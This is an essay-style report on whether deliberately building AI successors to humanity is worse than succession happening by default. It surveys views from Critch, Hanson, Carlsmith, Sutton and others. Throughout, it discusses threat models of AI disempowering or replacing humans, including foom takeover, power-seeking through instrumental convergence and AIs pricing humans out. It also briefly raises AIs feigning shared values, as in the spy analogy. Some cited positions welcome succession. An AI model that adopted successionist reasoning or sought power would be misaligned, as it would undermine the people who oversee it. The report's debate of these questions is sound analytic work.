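# Whether creating AI successors to humanity on purpose is worse than letting succession happen by default

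## What is being compared

Humans now decide most of what happens on Earth, but many people who think about the long-term future expect that to end. In debates about artificial intelligence, a successor is whatever replaces humanity in shaping the future. It may be a new species, a population of machines or some mixture, and humans may or may not survive beside it. Some people want to build successors, while others think that doing so would be among the worst things anyone could do. Much of the disagreement is about what would happen otherwise.

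This report compares two ways AI could succeed humanity. In the first, a laboratory sets out to build AI systems that will take over from humans, its staff decide what the systems will value, and the plan works. In the second, nobody plans this. Companies buy AI because it does the work for less, governments adopt it because rival governments have, and after some decades humans own little and decide little, or have died out. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future that humans and AIs share, describes how this second route could happen without open violence if people stand by while economic forces erode human influence.

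This report compares deliberate succession, in which people set out to create AI successors to humanity and design them, with default succession, which happens without anyone choosing it. Deliberate succession looks much worse. But if humans were going to lose their place anyway, it is less obvious what the designers have done wrong beyond swapping one set of machines for another. Some people conclude from this that building successors on purpose adds little moral risk, which is known as the default-trajectory argument.

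### Where the word "successionism" comes from

Successionism is the view that AI may or should succeed humanity. Rudolf Laine, an essayist who argues against it, credits the name to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, though Critch may not have been the first to use it. Critch offered the name "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* in 2024. He used it to mean foreseeing and accepting that machine species will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes.

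On this definition, accepting succession is enough to make someone a successionist. Critch includes people who think of AI systems as humanity's children, but also people who want money or victory for their own side and do not much mind what follows. He guesses, based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues and not a survey, that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Journalists tend to use the word for a stronger position. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox that says successionists believe AI is humanity's rightful heir and that it is wrong even to align it with human values.

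The idea is much older than the word. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that humans were creating their own successors in the form of machines, and in the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that robots would take over human roles. Jan Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the idea is catching on now because ideas often spread by explaining away a tension people feel, whether or not they are true.

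### Four things that might happen otherwise

Saying that the laboratory's act is worse than the default compares it with a baseline, which is what would happen if the laboratory did not go ahead. People in this debate have at least four different baselines in mind, so they mean different things by "worse than the default".

The slowest path is biological evolution. Given enough time, a species changes into something else or dies out, and humans presumably would too. On this path each generation raises the next and nobody is displaced. The laboratory's machines could live worse lives than those distant descendants, or behave worse. They would also arrive far sooner. If evolution would have taken a few hundred thousand years and the machines arrive in a few decades, the difference between the two outcomes includes all the human lives that would have been lived in between.

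Value drift is a quicker process, in which a population's values change over generations in ways that don't result from reflection its ancestors would endorse. The people of the year 3000 may still be human but care about things that would baffle or appal anyone alive today. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, counts AIs as descendants too, on the grounds that culture has long driven human evolution more than DNA has. Compared with value drift, the objection to creating AI successors would be that their values would be further from ours than those of our human descendants. A laboratory might avoid that objection if it could build machines that keep today's values. Replacing humans with those machines would still be worse for human survival, because drift leaves humans alive.

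Succession could also happen through economic displacement by AI that nobody intended as a successor. Critch describes this in the most detail. He divides industry into a machine economy (mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight), which can eventually sustain itself without people, and a human economy (health care, agriculture, education, entertainment), which only people need. He expects the human economy to decline as AI automates the machine economy, until humans die of pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. In 2024 he put the chance of extinction by this gradual route at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that humans die out after losing control of one of the first very capable systems.

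If the baseline is displacement, AI ends up in charge whether or not the laboratory acts, and humans may lose the same things either way, so the comparison is between one AI and another. Of the baselines that include a successor, this one is the most favorable to the laboratory. Displacement would not happen entirely by default, however, since Critch expects it to succeed only because between 1% and 10% of humans willingly tolerate it and gain power from it along the way.

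The last baseline is extinction with no successor, for example through nuclear war or an engineered pathogen. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down public speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists four speakers who argue from something like this baseline. They argue that civilizations tend to create threats to themselves, that humanity has often come close to destruction, and that AI could carry life that began on Earth beyond the planet. Under this baseline, "worse than the default" means worse than a planet without anyone to shape its future. Almost any successor is no worse than that, unless its existence is miserable or it does great harm to others.

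People switch between these baselines without noticing. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo reports a conversation with someone who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this wasn't his preferred outcome, but it was much better than everyone dying. He was judging the same future against two baselines at once, as worse than continued human control but better than extinction.

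The baseline can also depend on whether the choice belongs to one laboratory, the industry or humanity. If one laboratory stops, its competitors carry on and displacement may happen just as soon, but if all of them stop, it may never happen.

### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the default-trajectory argument runs as follows.

1. Succession will come anyway.
2. The default successor would be no better than a designed one.
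3. If both of these hold, designing a successor adds little wrong.

Each premise can fail while the others stand.

The first is a forecast. The AI builder whom Teslo met was relying on it when he described superintelligence as something "which we cannot stop at this point". The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, says that one can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe. A commenter on the essay *Varieties of Doom* summed up its position as being that there will have to be some successor, because unmodified humans cannot compete. (Extinction without a successor does not fit the premise as worded. To cover that case it would have to say that humans will lose their place anyway, whether or not anything takes it.)

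But the argument requires a high probability of default succession. Let *p* be the chance that humans lose their place to a default successor even if the laboratory does nothing. Let *H* be the value of a future that humans go on shaping and *D* the value of a default succession. The baseline is then worth *p* × *D* + (1 − *p*) × *H*. If the designed successor is exactly as good as the default one, it is also worth *D*, and building it on purpose loses (1 − *p*) × (*H* − *D*) relative to the baseline. The loss disappears only if succession is certain or if a human future is no better than the default.

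Even Critch, one of the most pessimistic forecasters, gave humanity around a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI, and he asked readers to treat that number as something to change. Some of the survivors might have no say in anything, so on his view the chance of humans keeping their place would be lower than 15%. But someone who thinks *H* is enormously greater than *D* will still consider even 5% or 10% of the gap significant.

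Premise 2 can fail even if succession is certain. If the default is value drift, the default successors are people, with families and feelings that we would recognise, and a laboratory could easily do worse. The premise is easier to defend if the default is an unplanned takeover by AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that humans' chances look especially terrible if they lose control without intending to. The same essay allows that people could plan for their own loss of control and try to make it go well, but says that this "seems super hard", so the laboratory can take only limited comfort from it. (The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further than premise 2 requires, and argues that designed successors could live better than humans do.)

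The third premise is a moral claim, and no forecast can establish it. A nurse who poisons a patient with one night left to live has still committed murder, even though she has barely changed the outcome.

### Losing control and ceasing to exist

So far "losing their place" has covered two different losses, which Laine separates. He uses "control successionism" for the view that something other than human judgement ought to decide where the future goes. He finds the mild versions reasonable. For example, AI officials might be provably incorruptible, which would allow forms of government that humans cannot run today. He is troubled by the version in which humans should not make choices at all, even about their own lives.

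According to Laine, the universe has moral value because it contains humans, and probably animals, for whom things feel good or bad. An experiential successionist holds that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs that have experiences, would also have moral worth and could be better than a human future.

Humans can lose control of civilization without dying out. Teslo describes a hope for this, called handover, that is common among people in San Francisco who want humanity to survive. Humans would live on in comfort while AI decides where civilization goes. It is also possible, though stranger, that people might keep control but stop having children, die out peacefully and leave behind AI that follows their instructions forever.

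It is often hard to tell which loss somebody has in mind. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species. But his sentence is also compatible with humans living on.

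Whether deliberate succession is worse than the default depends on whether humans lose only control or also their existence in each case. In the default Critch describes, humans lose both, so a laboratory that deliberately handed over control but kept humans alive and comfortable would leave them better off. If the default were instead that AI ran the economy and supported the humans who lived on, a laboratory that deliberately eliminated humans would cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

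### Transformation and replacement

In transformation, people add to their brains, change their biology or copy their minds into computers, and what they become takes over. In replacement, the successors are beings that somebody makes separately. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes a 2017 blog post in which Altman, the head of OpenAI, described both possibilities. He wrote that humans could be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or they could work out what a successful merge with it looks like.

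Torres thinks that most of Silicon Valley's believers in a posthuman future want transformation, and that talk of AI successionism obscures them. Torres also doubts that transformation would spare people who did not transform, because posthumans in charge would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources they consume. This is a guess about beings who do not exist yet, and people who hold what Torres calls the coexistence view reject it.

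Transformation may not last, either. Scott Alexander makes this point with chess in *Should The Future Be Human?*. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster team working with chess engines could beat an engine playing alone, but today the human adds nothing. Alexander expects that people who merge with AI will also fall behind separate AIs, though by slightly less than people who don't merge. If he is right, people who choose transformation to avoid replacement may only delay it.

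The distinction between transformation and replacement still matters morally. A person who is transformed may be the same person afterwards, so we can ask whether the change was good for them. Replacement creates new beings, and whether it can be good for them is a well-known puzzle.

### The non-identity problem

The puzzle is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a painful condition for life, though a life well worth living. If she waits three months, she will have a healthy child. Most people think she should wait. But a child conceived three months later would come from a different egg and sperm, and so would be a different child. If she does not wait, waiting would not have been better for the child she has, because that child would never have existed.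 She seems to have done something wrong, yet she has made nobody worse off.

Choices about successors have this structure on a very large scale. If the laboratory picks a design whose minds are often unhappy over one whose minds are content, the unhappy minds have not missed a better life, as long as their lives are worth living. Human children who never exist because machines took over cannot object. Default succession gives the same result, since economic upheaval and cultural change also alter who meets whom and which children they have. After a few centuries, hardly anyone would exist on both paths. One can still ask which world is better, but hardly anyone living by then could say that the other path would have been better for them.

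People alive when the laboratory acts, by contrast, exist on both paths, so the laboratory can harm them in the ordinary way, by killing them or taking away their say in how they live.

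## Our descendants would have had different values anyway

Even if nobody ever builds AI that could take over from humans, children will still grow up with values that surprise their parents. Robin Hanson argues that after enough generations, our human descendants will be about as foreign to us as the machines people worry about now. He suspects that most fear of AI is fear of future change in general.

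He made the case in 2023, when ChatGPT had just persuaded many people that human-like AI was close. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Humans are culturally very plastic. Anthropologists have documented people living by a huge range of values.
2. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track changes in technology and the economy.
3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

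Hanson infers that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behavior. AI researchers call a system aligned when its goals match those of the people it is meant to serve. By that standard, he says, "our default future was never going to be aligned", with or without AI.

A fiftyfold rise in the growth rate is less outlandish than it sounds, because by Hanson's account one has already happened. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says the world economy used to double about every thousand years and now doubles in less than twenty. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about five months. If culture sped up as much, someone with fifty years left to live would see as much change as 2,500 years would bring at today's rate. So we might have to share the world with descendants who don't share our values and are more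 powerful than us.

Hanson compared this default with the AI disaster his followers feared most, which futurists call foom. In a foom, one AI suddenly finds a way to improve itself, conquers the world, changes its values along the way and kills everyone. He admitted three differences. A foom produces descendants from metal and mathematics instead of sex and parenting, which he doubted could matter much. It also happens much faster, which he found implausible. And because one AI takes over instead of the whole world changing together, obsolete humans are less likely to keep their property rights.

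"Losing one's property rights" understates a foom, in which everyone now alive dies. In the drift scenario, older people can at least hope to retire to some corner of the economy and live off their investments, though Hanson says this is far from assured. If he is wrong about AI and property, the two scenarios differ in the way that matters most to people alive today.

### Would AI be stranger than our grandchildren?

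AI could still turn out far worse than human descendants whose values drift, so Hanson also has to explain why he doesn't expect that. In his 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he predicts something like ordinary capitalism, in which many organizations supply many AIs, customers buy the ones that behave well, and makers who get the values wrong suffer most of the consequences. He expects companies to design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs have to fit into jobs and social roles humans now fill.

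A 2023 forum linkpost to the essay quotes him putting the probability of a foom at much less than one percent. A foom would require a sudden leap in technology that improves many abilities at once and stays secret within one project, and he considers each of these conditions rare.

Hanson expects the threats that restrain people to restrain AIs too, even if AIs aren't kind. Working adults could in principle kill all the retirees and take their savings. According to Hanson, economists don't think altruism is the main reason such grabs rarely happen. People fear punishment and disapproval, and anyone who joins one grab has to worry about being the victim of the next. Even law-abiding AIs might gradually become richer than humans, who could then live comfortably but would no longer run civilization. Hanson notes that many critics find this unacceptable even if the AIs earn their position under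 the rules we now apply to each other.

He goes further in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, also in Quillette. He writes that developers are giving AIs our taste for laughter, friendship, art and democracy, and that AIs will pass it on to the AIs they build. He compares people who want to prevent this to someone who forbids anyone to leave Earth, on the grounds that space is bigger and its inhabitants would one day dominate those who stayed behind. Nobody lives in space yet, so those inhabitants would be our own descendants rather than an existing rival group.

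The analogy works only if AIs inherit what we care about. Emigrants from Earth would clearly start out like us, since they would have human minds and a human upbringing, but people doubt that AIs would. Hanson also calls it an evolutionary mistake to fight one's own descendants for being strange, because natural selection favors creatures that favor their descendants. But people have no duty to want what natural selection favors, and couples who use contraception, for example, usually aren't making a mistake.

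Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, which means singling out a group for suspicion because it is different. In his January 2024 essay *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith interprets Hanson as responding to two separate fears. The first is that AIs are more likely than future humans to commit murder, overthrow governments and seize property. The second is that AIs are more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. If both beliefs are false, fearing AIs more than future humans is just favoritism toward our own kind.

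Carlsmith replies that fear of those who are different is sometimes justified. If Bob likes murdering people, it isn't bigoted to want to keep him out of power. Carlsmith also points out that the people most worried about AI generally don't mind that it runs on silicon, and would care about its welfare if it had feelings.

Value drift is relevant only to the fear that the future will be worthless. It doesn't address the fear of violence, since our descendants could stop caring about everything we love without harming anyone, and an AI could share many of our tastes and still seize power. To address that fear, Hanson has to rely on his claims about jobs and laws, and Carlsmith thinks both need more argument.

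Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that people will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the claim that AIs will have human-like values. A spy can do an office job well for years without sharing the employer's values. Hanson has an answer, which the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars* from a debate between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace. We get children to share our values by putting them in situations where they have to act as though they already do, and eventually they do. Hanson asks why the same method would not work on AIs.

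Training might not instill values in an AI the way school does in children, because children arrive at school with brains much like their teachers'. The same pressure on a different kind of mind could produce the same behavior without the same values behind it. Hanson told Grace that ChatGPT does care about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars*, because we made it care. She answered that it could briefly pretend to. Readers of the linkpost disagreed in a similar way. One thought that today's technology comes nowhere near letting developers choose an AI's values. Another thought that GPT-4 plainly had roughly the values its makers chose, but allowed that this might all be deception.

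Carlsmith also worries that the laws that protect people from murder may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. Hanson's example of the retirees is not very reassuring, because retirees are safe partly because workers expect to retire themselves and many retirees are workers' parents, while no AI expects to become human. Whether people with power fear being the next victims also depends on whom they exclude from the law's protection. European settlers in America took land from its inhabitants for centuries without putting their own property in much danger.

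A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defends Hanson by pointing out that AIs may not act as one group, just as smart people don't think of themselves as a side, though they could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces. Another commenter replies that this assumes there are many well-aligned AIs, and that without them the outcome might look the same to us. Disunity would make it harder for AIs to plan a coup, but it would protect humans less if they had nothing left to sell, since AIs could price them out of food and land without coordinating. Hanson considers a sudden version of this likely enough that he suggests people buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs.

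### A reason for more control

Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's claim that human values would drift, even without AI, until our descendants were like paperclippers to us. (A paperclipper is an imaginary AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips.) If Hanson is right, Carlsmith says, anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to exert more control over it, including over what future humans value, rather than a reason to stop worrying about AI.

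Value drift matters for the default-trajectory argument because, if it were severe enough, a human future would be worth no more than a default succession, and designing an equally good successor would lose nothing. But the human future would be worth so little only because nobody was guiding how values change. If people can influence that change, a third future is possible, and it may be worth far more than either of the other two.

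Carlsmith admits that controlling the values of future people makes him uncomfortable, but he says it need not mean fixing today's opinions forever, because people could leave room for moral progress that they would endorse on reflection. He says it need not mean brainwashing anyone either. He imagines a boulder rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who wants to maximize paperclips. If you divert it toward a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she doesn't exist. Carlsmith concedes that training an AI today looks more like altering an existing mind than choosing between buttons, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious there.

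Hanson objects to control mainly because it would require worldwide coordination to prevent strange changes. In his debate with Grace, he feared that humans would coordinate in this way, as he thinks they did with nuclear energy, and that our civilization would then stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather we expand into the universe, even if our descendants are very weird. He also doubted that delaying change to control it better would make any difference in the long run.

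A third option is to work out how value drift operates before allowing much of it. A reply to *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* proposes this and says it is worth taking more than ten of the next billion years to do. Its author accepts that people might never finish and could stifle the future for good, but points out that a million-year delay would still be much shorter than a billion-year one. Hanson thinks people learn little about a thing by thinking about it without doing it. He told Grace that people in 1960 would not have understood computers much better after twenty years of thought. But a badly designed computer is easier to correct than a successor that has taken over.

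### What the ancient Greeks would have wanted

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not control the future to make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad about the process that gave them their values. If the future were full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

He proposes asking the Greeks instead whether they would be glad, on reflection, that they did not make our values more Greek. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. According to one traditional view, if we could explain to him why this is wrong, he would come to agree. On that view, if he had prevented later generations from abolishing slavery, he would have been making a mistake by his own standards.

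If the ancient Greeks would approve of us, leaving human values alone has gone well so far. In that case, drift has not produced anything like a paperclipper, and the human default looks much better than misaligned AI. Hanson cannot easily accept this account, because he says in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024) that changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". If so, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful reflection, and we would be horrified by our descendants in the same way. Carlsmith asks why that should make anyone content to let values drift.

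Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be. So does the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects AI to destroy everything of value. In Lantz's paraphrase of his debate with Hanson, Mowshowitz says that an average ancient Greek would get over the shock and see a lot of good in our world. Hanson answers that the Greek would mind that we have stopped worshipping his gods and respecting family lineages, that we talk back to authority, and that we care more about romance than about family duty. Mowshowitz thinks that many of the old values were practical. Someone who worshipped Apollo to get results would stop once he learned that it didn't work. Hanson replies that most people did not regard their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical.

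It also depends on which Greek we ask. A slave in Athens would have approved of abolition without any philosophical discussion, so part of what looks like a change in a society's values may be a change in whose values count. A Greek who welcomed the end of slavery might still regret that people stopped worshipping the gods. That person would have wanted to steer the future in some respects and leave it alone in others, which is closer to Carlsmith's position than to Hanson's.

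A disagreement about how to measure a change in values underlies this one. Grace suggested to Hanson that people have core values, such as experiencing happiness, which change much less than the values that serve them. Hanson said that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that people rarely know which of their own goals are fundamental. He described a ladder of abstraction and could find no principle for where to stop on it. You might not mind if one hip-hop song disappears as long as people still like hip-hop, or if hip-hop disappears as long as people like music, or even if music disappears as long as people enjoy something complex and skillful.

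If we define our values narrowly, even our grandchildren won't share them, but if we define them broadly enough, most humans who ever lived have shared them. Mowshowitz said he would be mostly fine with a civilization that spread across the galaxy with the values of China in 2000 BC, because of how biological humans work. If he is right, there are limits to how far human values drift, and those limits may not apply to AI. Hanson accepts that AI could in principle have any values, but expects that in practice early AIs will stay close to the human roles they fill.

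### How fast do values change?

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries from seven waves of the World Values Survey, conducted between 1981 and 2022. For the 40 questions about values that appear in every wave, they converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the standard deviation to measure how far apart the countries' averages were in each wave.

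Countries grew further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The gap widened most on questions about individual freedom and obedience. The standard deviation rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and most recent Australian surveys, the share of people who chose obedience fell from 39% to 18%. In Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

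These numbers support Hanson's claim that culture is plastic. Between 2000 and 2020, Canada's average answer on homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74. Some of the 2020 respondents were presumably adults in 2000, so a shift this large can happen well within a lifetime.

His claim that culture changes at the pace of the economy has weaker support. Income per person in Hong Kong rose along almost the same path as in Canada, from about $25,000 to about $50,000, but Hong Kong's average on the same question rose only from 0.29 to 0.44. Jackson and Medvedev tested five national characteristics, including inequality and political rights, and only income predicted how unusual a country's values were. But they found no significant link between income and unusual values within Asia or within Africa.

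They also found that the divergence slowed. In 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not significantly further between the 2000s and the 2010s. This doesn't prove that values stopped changing, because countries that all move in the same direction at the same speed stay equally far apart. The study measured how far countries' values moved from each other, whereas Hanson's argument is about how far people's values move from those of their ancestors.

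Forty years of data can show that values sometimes change quickly, but not whether the changes accumulate. Suppose values move by one unit each generation. If every move is in the same direction, they will be a hundred units away after a hundred generations, around the year 4500. If each move is in a random direction, the typical distance will be about ten units, the square root of a hundred. If something keeps pulling values back, they may never get more than a few units away. Forty years is less than two generations, and over so short a period the three cases can look alike.

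The questions have limits too. At the pace of 2000 to 2020, Canada's answer on homosexuality would reach the top of the scale in the early 2040s. People's values might then keep changing in ways that nobody in 1981 thought to ask about. The answers also don't show whether people changed their minds by reflecting or by going along with their neighbors, which is what Carlsmith's test depends on. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that their findings may be specific to the decades after decolonization and the end of the Cold War.

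Hanson gives some reason to think that human values do revert after they change. In *Our Big Oops* he suggests that as people become richer and safer, they return to the ways of their forager ancestors, with more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, religion and self-control. If this tendency is still this strong after thousands of years of farming, people are less plastic than his first assumption implies. AIs have no forager ancestors of their own, so they have no such earlier way of life to return to.

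### Drift as a danger in itself

In 2023 Hanson wanted people to accept that their descendants would be different, but a year later he was frightened, and *Our Big Oops* explains why. He thinks cultures evolve much as species do, because groups copy successful behavior and those with harmful customs shrink or disappear. He compares this to driving a car, which stays on the road only if the road doesn't bend too quickly for the driver to react.

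In about 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, all reluctant to change. War, famine and disease soon destroyed any that adopted harmful customs. Since then, Hanson says, these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into one shared by elites everywhere. Cultures rarely die now because people are rich, healthy and at peace. Meanwhile the economy changes much faster, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. As a result, norms drift away from what would keep a society going. Hanson's clearest example is falling fertility.

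Hanson expects world population to fall, innovation to stop, and small religious groups with many children to inherit the world. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every twenty years. At that rate, they would number about 400 million in two centuries and 8 billion in a little under three. Hanson considers them good people, but told Ivan that they do not value open intellectual inquiry, which is what Hanson values most in our culture. He thinks democracy and gender equality are also at risk.

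The divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found counts against the idea that the world now has a single culture, although they surveyed general populations and Hanson is mainly talking about elites. Hanson told Ivan that even ten cultures would be very few compared with hundreds of thousands. Ivan gives other reasons for doubt in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, which he wrote after the interview. The economist Charles Jones, whose model Hanson relies on to link falling population with the end of innovation, says his results are not a forecast. The cultural evolution scholar Robert Boyd thinks modern scientific institutions have made progress depend less on the number of people.

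Hanson's forecast also weakens his 2023 argument. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he estimates that without human-level AI or brain emulations, humanity has a bit over half a century's worth of progress left. If he is right, a fiftyfold acceleration won't happen without either technology. The default future would still be unaligned, because people with Amish values would disagree with us about much. But they would take over centuries from now, after everyone alive today is dead, and they would still be human.

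Ivan asked Hanson why he was so worried about losing our culture when he had always welcomed AI descendants. Hanson said his first priority is for something of us to continue. After that, he thinks it makes sense to pick the few things you care about most and try to get them into the future. For AI, he suggests asking which AI future you would prefer and pushing toward it. Here Hanson concedes much of what Carlsmith wanted. If it is reasonable to worry that the Amish will not value open inquiry, it is also reasonable to worry about what AIs will value.

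In other ways the newer work strengthens Hanson's case for AI. If human culture is failing, not just changing, the alternative to AI is worse than he supposed in 2023. Many AIs competing for work would face strong selection again, because people could copy them so cheaply that their wages would fall to subsistence. He writes that if digital minds might fix cultural drift, this "seems a reason to prefer them". *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* explains that people could block this by loving AIs so much that they protect them from capitalism, or by fearing them so much that they tie them to human culture by law. Hanson hopes for an attitude in between.

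A reader of that post asked why humans would want more adaptive AI cultures when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude us. Hanson is right that a culture has to survive to preserve anything, but selection preserves whatever helps a culture spread, which may or may not include open inquiry. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out a circularity in Hanson's position, since he wants to save cherished parts of our culture from natural selection while blaming our decline on people who resist it. *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* takes the opposite view from Hanson, treating cultural evolution among AIs as an existential risk.

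Hanson still thinks we should let digital minds change their values about as much as humans would have changed theirs without them, even if it happens much faster. But the speed matters to people alive at the time. When change takes centuries, each generation can live among people who mostly share its values and can approve of the small changes it sees. If AIs' values changed by the same amount in twenty years, people alive today would have to live with the result.

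Hanson's remedy for cultural drift also gives little help to a laboratory that wants to design humanity's successors. He expects AI to cure the drift only if AIs are free to develop their own cultures. A laboratory that fixed their values in advance would block the cure, and one that left them free would choose only their starting point.

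## Succession cannot be prevented

Robin Hanson fears that people will join forces to stop strange descendants from taking over the world. Others think nobody could prevent such a takeover. If the latter are right, the first premise of the default-trajectory argument is true, and a laboratory that builds successors only brings about sooner what would have happened anyway.

Hans Moravec made an early version of this claim in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and he thought competition would make people adopt them. He argued that if the United States alone halted technological development, it would fall to hostile armies or lose out to its trading partners. Moravec didn't mind the prospect of succession, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes him calling future machines "our progeny" and "ourselves in more potent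 form".

Moravec's example is about one country stopping alone, so it doesn't show what would happen if every country able to build such machines stopped together.

Richard Sutton's version is more general. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, an argument in four steps:

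1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is "sort of inevitable", and Patel agreed with all four steps of his argument. But Sutton predicts succession either to AI or to "AI-enabled, augmented humans". The second would be transformation, so someone could accept the whole argument and still deny that machines will replace us. Sutton also told Patel that the range of futures he considers inevitable includes good and bad outcomes.

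### Does anyone have to be in charge?

Sutton's first step is true, since there is no world government. But people could prevent superintelligence without agreeing about how the world should be run. They would only have to agree not to build it, and only the governments and companies capable of building it would have to take part. In 1987, countries that agreed on little else decided in Montreal to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. That agreement was easier to reach and carry out because industry could find substitutes.

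*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a future in which a similar agreement on AI fails. Most countries agree to slow down automation, but any country that cheats captures world markets, while companies elsewhere still depend on humans and struggle to compete. The essay calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does.

A race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma only if each country expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back. A country that races in that situation has a probability *q* of losing control of what it builds and suffering a loss *L*. Otherwise it makes a gain *g*. The expected value of racing is (1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *L*, compared with zero for holding back, so racing is better only if *q* is less than *g* / (*g* + *L*). If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good,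 a government that put *q* above 10% would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did too.

If the rival is already racing, though, the country is exposed to the danger anyway and may as well race. So either both hold back or both race, depending on whether they trust each other and whether each can check what the other is doing. A government that thinks *q* is tiny will race regardless. Without a world government, restraint is difficult but possible.

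### Figuring out intelligence

Sutton gives no date for his second step. He thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are the wrong place to start because they imitate what people say and don't learn from experience. So he isn't relying on them to bring about succession. But people may not need to understand intelligence to build it, since the developers of language models can't explain much of what goes on inside the models.

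Understanding how minds work might also help humans stay in charge. Sutton told Patel that, unlike with children, we will understand how designed minds work and can therefore change them. People who understood minds that well could presumably choose what the ones they built would want. The fourth step therefore becomes less obvious the more completely researchers succeed at the second.

Sutton's third step is plausible as a claim about technology, because human ability doesn't seem to be a natural limit. Patel pointed out that the Go program AlphaGo could beat any human player, and that its successor AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. But this doesn't show that people will choose to build AI with general abilities beyond their own. If one laboratory declines, a rival may carry on, but that point only repeats Sutton's first step.

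### What would the most intelligent agents want?

The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Sutton borrows the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He also told Patel that the reward function, which scores how well a learning system is doing, is "arbitrary". A chess program might be rewarded for winning, and a squirrel for getting nuts. Together, these views imply that an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and have almost any goal, including one that gives it little use for power.

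The usual reply is that power is useful for almost any goal. A program whose goal is to win at chess could use more computers, and it can't win if someone switches it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. But how much power an agent seeks depends on its goal. A program whose goal is to win every possible game of chess forever has much more reason to take over the world than one whose goal is to finish today's game and then let its owner decide what to do next.

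Humans dominate the other apes largely because we are more intelligent, which seems to support Sutton. But natural selection also gave us a desire for food, territory, status and children, and chimpanzees never had a chance to breed us for obedience. Among people, who all have roughly these desires, intelligence and power are only loosely correlated. The physicists who built the atomic bomb, for example, did not decide where to drop it. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls such weapons.

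Sutton might answer that only some AIs need to want power. If there are millions of AIs with different goals, the ones that seek power will tend to gain more of it, and over time they may run everything, even if the rest don't care. This is a better argument, but it assumes that nobody stops the power-seekers. If most superintelligent AIs were loyal to humans, they could help stop the others. So Sutton still needs a premise about what most AIs will want.

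The philosopher Leonard Dung states the missing premises in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He argues that if people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, incentives and failures of coordination will lead them to do so. He adds that making such AI behave as intended is a hard technical problem, and that taking power from humans is useful for many of the goals a badly built AI might have. Either claim could be false. If engineers solve the technical problem, the most intelligent agents may gain resources only on behalf of the people they work for.

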